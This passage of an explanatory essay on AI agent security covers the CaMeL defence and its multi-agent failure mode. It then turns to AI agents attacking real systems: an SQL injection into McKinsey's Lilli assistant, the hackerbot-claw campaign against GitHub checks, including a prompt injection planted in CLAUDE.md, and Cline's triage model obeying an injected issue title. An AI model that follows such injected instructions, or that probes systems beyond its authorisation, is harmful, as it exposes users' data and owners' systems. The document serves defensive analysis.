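A quarantined model reads the notes, but it can't send e-mails or use any other tool. If the notes contain an instruction to send Ana's passwords to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the passwords aren't sent because the program has no step for sending them. The privileged model never receives the notes, so the attacker can't change the program.

Let u be Ana's request, which CaMeL trusts, and let d be everything the agent reads from outside. The guarantee is:

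> For all d: the agent takes only actions that the program written for u allows.

This again covers every input an attacker can supply, but S now concerns the agent's actions instead of harm, so the system can enforce it. The trusted base includes the software that runs the program, the descriptions of the tools and Ana's request, but not the models' ability to recognise an attack.

The guarantee doesn't stop every attack. An attacker could use the notes to make the quarantined model write a false summary, which Ben would receive. If the program looked up Ben's address in the notes, the attacker could replace it with another. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security policies before each action. A policy might forbid sending private data to an address found in an untrusted file. Somebody has to write these policies, and a missing one has the same effect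 as Cloudflare's missing check.

The main drawback of CaMeL is that it can't complete some tasks. If Ana asks her assistant to do whatever her landlord's latest e-mail requests, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the e-mail. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, but Nasr and colleagues say that designs like this noticeably reduce what an agent can do. They left CaMeL out of the twelve defences they tested because the agent's plan doesn't depend on the attacker's text in most of the chosen scenarios, so their attacks were bound to fail there.

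The guarantee also weakens when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent for information about job applicants from a database, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained an injection, which survived in the summary. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted data but included it in its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent trusted the whole instruction as if it came from a user, and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

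Each agent had followed its own program, so each guarantee held even though the system as a whole failed. Wi-Fi had similarly been open to the KRACK attack despite two sound security proofs. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, every system of several such agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, which is roughly what database programmers did. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. They ran these tests without any security policies, so the results cover only attempts to change which actions the agents take. An attacker might still have changed the data inside a permitted action. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL,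 but the loss was modest for the strongest models, which were better at planning without seeing the data.

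## AI agents against deployed AI products

CaMeL limits the damage when somebody deceives an agent's model. But a finished AI product also has a website, a database and user accounts, and an attacker who gets in through one of those may not need to deceive the model. In early 2026, AI agents attacked the internal assistant of a large consulting firm and automated code reviewers in public software projects.

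### Two hours to reach Lilli's database

Lilli is McKinsey's internal AI assistant, which consultants use to search company documents and prepare client work. On 28 February 2026, a small security firm called CodeWall pointed its AI agent at Lilli without giving it a password or any inside knowledge. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that within two hours the agent could read and change the entire live database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens.

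The agent found public documentation for more than 200 addresses through which other programs could communicate with Lilli. Twenty-two of them didn't require a login, and one of those recorded users' searches in the database. A search arrived as a field name and a value, roughly like this:

```
{"query": "airline pricing"}
```

Lilli's programmers kept the value separate from the database command but pasted the field name, here `query`, directly into it, so an attacker could put commands in the field name. This is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands, and it is one of the oldest kinds of web flaw.

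The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names word for word. It made 15 attempts, learning a little more about the command from each message, until real data came back. According to CodeWall, McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw for more than two years, and ZAP, a widely used scanner that CodeWall tried, missed it too. Lilli's own web page presumably always sends the same field names, so, as with Cloudflare's library, only an attacker's inputs would reveal the problem.

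CodeWall gives these figures for what the agent could reach:

| Data | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million |
| Passages from McKinsey's documents, prepared for searching | 3.68 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Model configurations, including system instructions | 95 |

Lilli's instructions may be the most serious item. They were in the same database and told Lilli how to answer questions, cite sources and refuse requests. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, for example to make Lilli slip confidential information into documents meant for clients. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any of them. It warns that such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the owner has set the database to record every change.

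### What McKinsey confirmed

McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention CodeWall's figures, the system instructions or the ability to change data.

The figure of 728,000 files is in dispute. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey says the files were stored separately and were "never at risk", so the agent may have seen only their names. The other figures don't necessarily contradict McKinsey, because CodeWall could have had the database count its 46.5 million messages without reading what clients had told McKinsey.

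CodeWall is therefore the only source for the two hours, the $20, the amounts of data, the ability to rewrite the instructions and the lack of human help. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. He also told The Stack that McKinsey had proofread and amended his article before publication. If so, a serious error is less likely, but McKinsey hasn't publicly endorsed the article.

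### hackerbot-claw and the automatic checks on GitHub

The other attacker targeted projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and many projects run automatic checks on each proposal. Some of these checks have permission to change the project itself. If such a check also runs code from the proposal, that code gets the same permission, even if a stranger wrote it.

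Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw opened 16 proposals and two bug reports across nine projects, according to *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, one of the companies attacked. The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. It is unclear how much a person directed it. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub has since removed the account.

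The fullest description of the campaign comes from Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, whose company, StepSecurity, sells protection against such attacks:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner | The attacker stole an access token, hid the project from the public and deleted years of releases |
| awesome-go, a popular list of software | The attacker stole a token that allowed changes to the project |
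| Akri | The attacker's commands ran |
| Datadog's scanner for infrastructure code | The attacker's commands ran and added a harmless change on a separate branch |
| A Microsoft AI project | The commands probably ran, since a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes |
| RustPython | GitHub's machine began to run the commands, but an encoding error stopped them |
| Ambient Code's platform | An AI reviewer refused the attacker's instructions |

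Sharma gives totals of four, five and six successful attacks in different parts of one article, presumably because some results are uncertain. InfoQ counts five. Datadog and Aqua Security have confirmed the attacks on their projects. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a Linux Foundation security advisory, describes the attack on Akri.

Several of these attacks resemble the one on Lilli. At Microsoft and RustPython, the attacker hid commands in a branch name (a branch is a separate line of work on the code), and at Datadog in a file name. The automatic checks pasted those names into commands, as Lilli had done with field names.

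### A reviewer that refused

Ambient Code's platform used Claude to review proposed changes. Before each review, Claude read a file of project instructions called CLAUDE.md. The attacker proposed a change that replaced this file with a prompt injection containing instructions for Claude to add a line to the project's front page, save the edit and post a comment approving the proposal.

Sharma reports that the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the trick and warned the maintainers. The attacker then disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines, and the reviewer refused again. If the attacker's profile was accurate, it was also a Claude model.

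Sharma calls Claude's refusal the only defence that held. But according to the article, the project had also restricted Claude's tools so that it could read proposals and post comments but not change files. If deceived, Claude could not have altered the front page itself, though it could have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a hurried maintainer to accept the proposal.

### Why one refusal was not enough

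Datadog's experience on 27 February shows the limits of relying on a model to refuse malicious instructions. At 5:44 a.m., the attacker's commands ran in the company's infrastructure scanner. They went straight to a shell, a program that runs whatever commands it receives, so Claude had no chance to refuse them. Less than two hours later, Claude refused a prompt injection in a bug report for another Datadog project, and it refused a second shortly afterwards.

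Datadog had prepared for a successful break-in. Whatever the attacker's code tried to do, automatic checks could not change the main version of Datadog's code or approve proposed changes, and the one attacked had no access to important secrets.

A model that refuses an instruction once may follow it on another attempt. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. The figure is 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% after only ten attempts for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If attempts are independent, the chance of success against Opus 4.6 is about 0.24% per attempt.

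More than 10,000 public projects used Anthropic's tool for running Claude on GitHub in their checks. At a success rate of about 0.24%, one attempt against each of 10,000 checks would succeed about 24 times. The real number could be very different, since many checks ignore input from strangers or give Claude few tools, but an automated attacker can try them all with little effort.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a report that another project's AI model did obey an attacker's instructions. The model sorted bug reports for Cline, a programming assistant, and the attacker put the instructions in the title of one. The attacker then obtained the token used to publish new versions of Cline. For eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also got a separate AI agent with full access to their computer. About 4,000 people downloaded this version.

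### What followed at Trivy

The worst damage came from Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that many companies run automatically on their software. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the company replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy that collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. The attacker also altered Trivy's GitHub add-on to steal secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw nothing unusual. According to Proulx's *20 Days Later* (2026), more than 10,000 automatic checks used that add-on.

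It isn't clear how much of this an AI agent did. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* traces the original token theft to a different account, about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. One of Trivy's maintainers believes the same attacker probably controlled both accounts. The day after the malicious release, Proulx wrote that how the attacker had got back in was still an open question. Aqua Security links the March malware to a known criminal group and doesn't mention an AI agent.

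Finding the original flaw didn't require AI either. BoostSecurity's rule-based scanner had flagged Trivy's faulty check on 29 November 2025, three months before the theft.

### The parts of an AI product

An attacker can target six parts of a product like Lilli, and ordinary verification can establish different things about each:

- Web interface: this is ordinary software. Developers can test or prove that, apart from logging in, no request without a valid login reads or changes the database.
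- Accounts: developers can check what each user, program and token may do, and remove permissions that nobody needs.
- Tools: developers can verify the code that limits the model's actions, such as a rule that a reviewer may comment but not change files.
- Stored data: developers can verify who may read or change it. They can't verify how the model will react to every text it contains.
- Instructions: developers can verify that the model receives the approved version, but not that it will always follow it.
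- Model: developers can confirm that they are running the right one. For its behaviour, they mostly have to rely on tests.

Lilli could protect its instructions much as a chip protects its firmware, by keeping a hash of the approved text outside the database and checking the stored text against it before each conversation. An attacker who could change only the database could still rewrite the instructions, but Lilli would not use the altered version.

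Attackers mostly targeted McKinsey and the GitHub projects through parts that developers could have verified. The models may still have been vulnerable, because an attacker who finds an open database has no reason to spend time manipulating a model. Once developers close the easier routes, attackers are likely to target the model more often. Restrictions on the model's accounts and tools will then determine how much damage they can do.

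### The attacker as a hazard

Developers can look for such weaknesses by running their own AI attackers, but doing so is itself hazardous. In 2026, agents undergoing security tests at several AI laboratories reached real outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

A tester therefore needs limits that hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. Sharma points out that every attack by hackerbot-claw relied on a connection to the same outside domain, which a list of permitted addresses would have blocked. A similar list can keep a testing agent away from other people's systems. It doesn't protect the system under test, because an agent with Lilli's level of access could delete the database without connecting to any other address. Testing a copy that contains invented data is safer.

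### Consent, scope and responsibility

Security testers need the owner's permission, which normally covers particular systems and methods. McKinsey had published rules for researchers looking for flaws in its systems. Price told The Stack that following those rules "(in our view) counts as explicit authorization". McKinsey didn't accuse him of breaking the rules, but its statement refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party", which suggests it didn't consider him authorised. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* also calls the access unauthorised.

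An agent may miss the limits of even clear permission. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm each flaw, but its agent combined two flaws to read individual employees' search histories, and whether that was necessary is a matter of judgement. The agent also found references to more than 266,000 document stores at OpenAI. McKinsey can permit tests of its own systems, but not of OpenAI's. An agent needs a rule that makes it stop at this point, where a human tester would probably stop and ask anyway.

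hackerbot-claw had no such permission to point to. Its profile spoke of research, and the prompt injections it sent to Datadog called themselves a security test, but anyone can write that. Robinson's advisory treated the campaign as an active attack.

Computer crime laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for instance, makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent can't be prosecuted, so responsibility has to rest with people, such as whoever started it. CodeWall stresses that its agent suggested McKinsey as a target. It is still fairly easy to say who was responsible, because Price had asked a model for suitable organisations and CodeWall then decided to attack this one.

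An agent that has permission to test one system may break into another. If its operator didn't know or intend this, a criminal charge could be difficult to prove. The owner of the second system might still claim compensation if the operator had been careless, for instance by giving the agent unrestricted internet access. Operators can reduce this risk by agreeing in writing which systems the agent may test, enforcing that list outside the agent, recording everything the agent does, and having a person ready to stop it.
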